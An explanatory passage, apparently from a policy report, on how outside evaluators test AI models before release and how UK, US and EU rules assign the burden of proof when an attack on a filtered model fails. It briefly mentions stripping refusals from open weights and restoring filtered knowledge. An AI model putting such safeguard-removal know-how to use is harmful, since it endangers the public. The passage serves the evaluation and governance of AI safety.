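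Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets and a version of the model without safeguards is dangerous in the wrong hands. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and on-site review can probably manage these risks. If a developer will soon release a model's weights, keeping them secret is no reason to limit access, although the training data may still need protection.

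CAISI had the full weights of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it could have gone further by removing the refusals or fine-tuning the model, as anyone who downloads it can.

### Who must do more when the tester finds nothing

Suppose an outside tester attacks a filtered model and fails to make it dangerous.

| Body | Who must do more | Why |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody | Worrying results trigger more tests, and the institute doesn't certify models |
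| US centre | Nobody, under its published guidance | The guidance is voluntary |
| EU, for signatories of the Code | The developer | It must justify the release, allow for under-elicitation and keep its report up to date |

In practice, a developer in Britain or the United States is free to proceed after a negative result, whether the test was weak or strong, unless the developer or the tester chooses to keep testing. Neither country's testing body claims that a negative result proves safety.

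The Code keeps the burden of proof on the developer. A signatory must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, so citing the failed attack isn't enough. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months, and sooner if better evaluation methods cast doubt on the original tests. A paper describing an easier way to restore filtered knowledge could therefore require an early update, even if the original tests had seemed conclusive.

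The developer still chooses its own risk levels and margin, so the burden may be light in practice unless the AI Office challenges those choices. The Code is stricter about missing tests, and a developer that can't find a qualified outside evaluator must count the lack of external evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. An evaluator who had only four days and could only prompt a filtered model may have learned very little more than no evaluation would have shown, so the developer should treat that result with similar caution.
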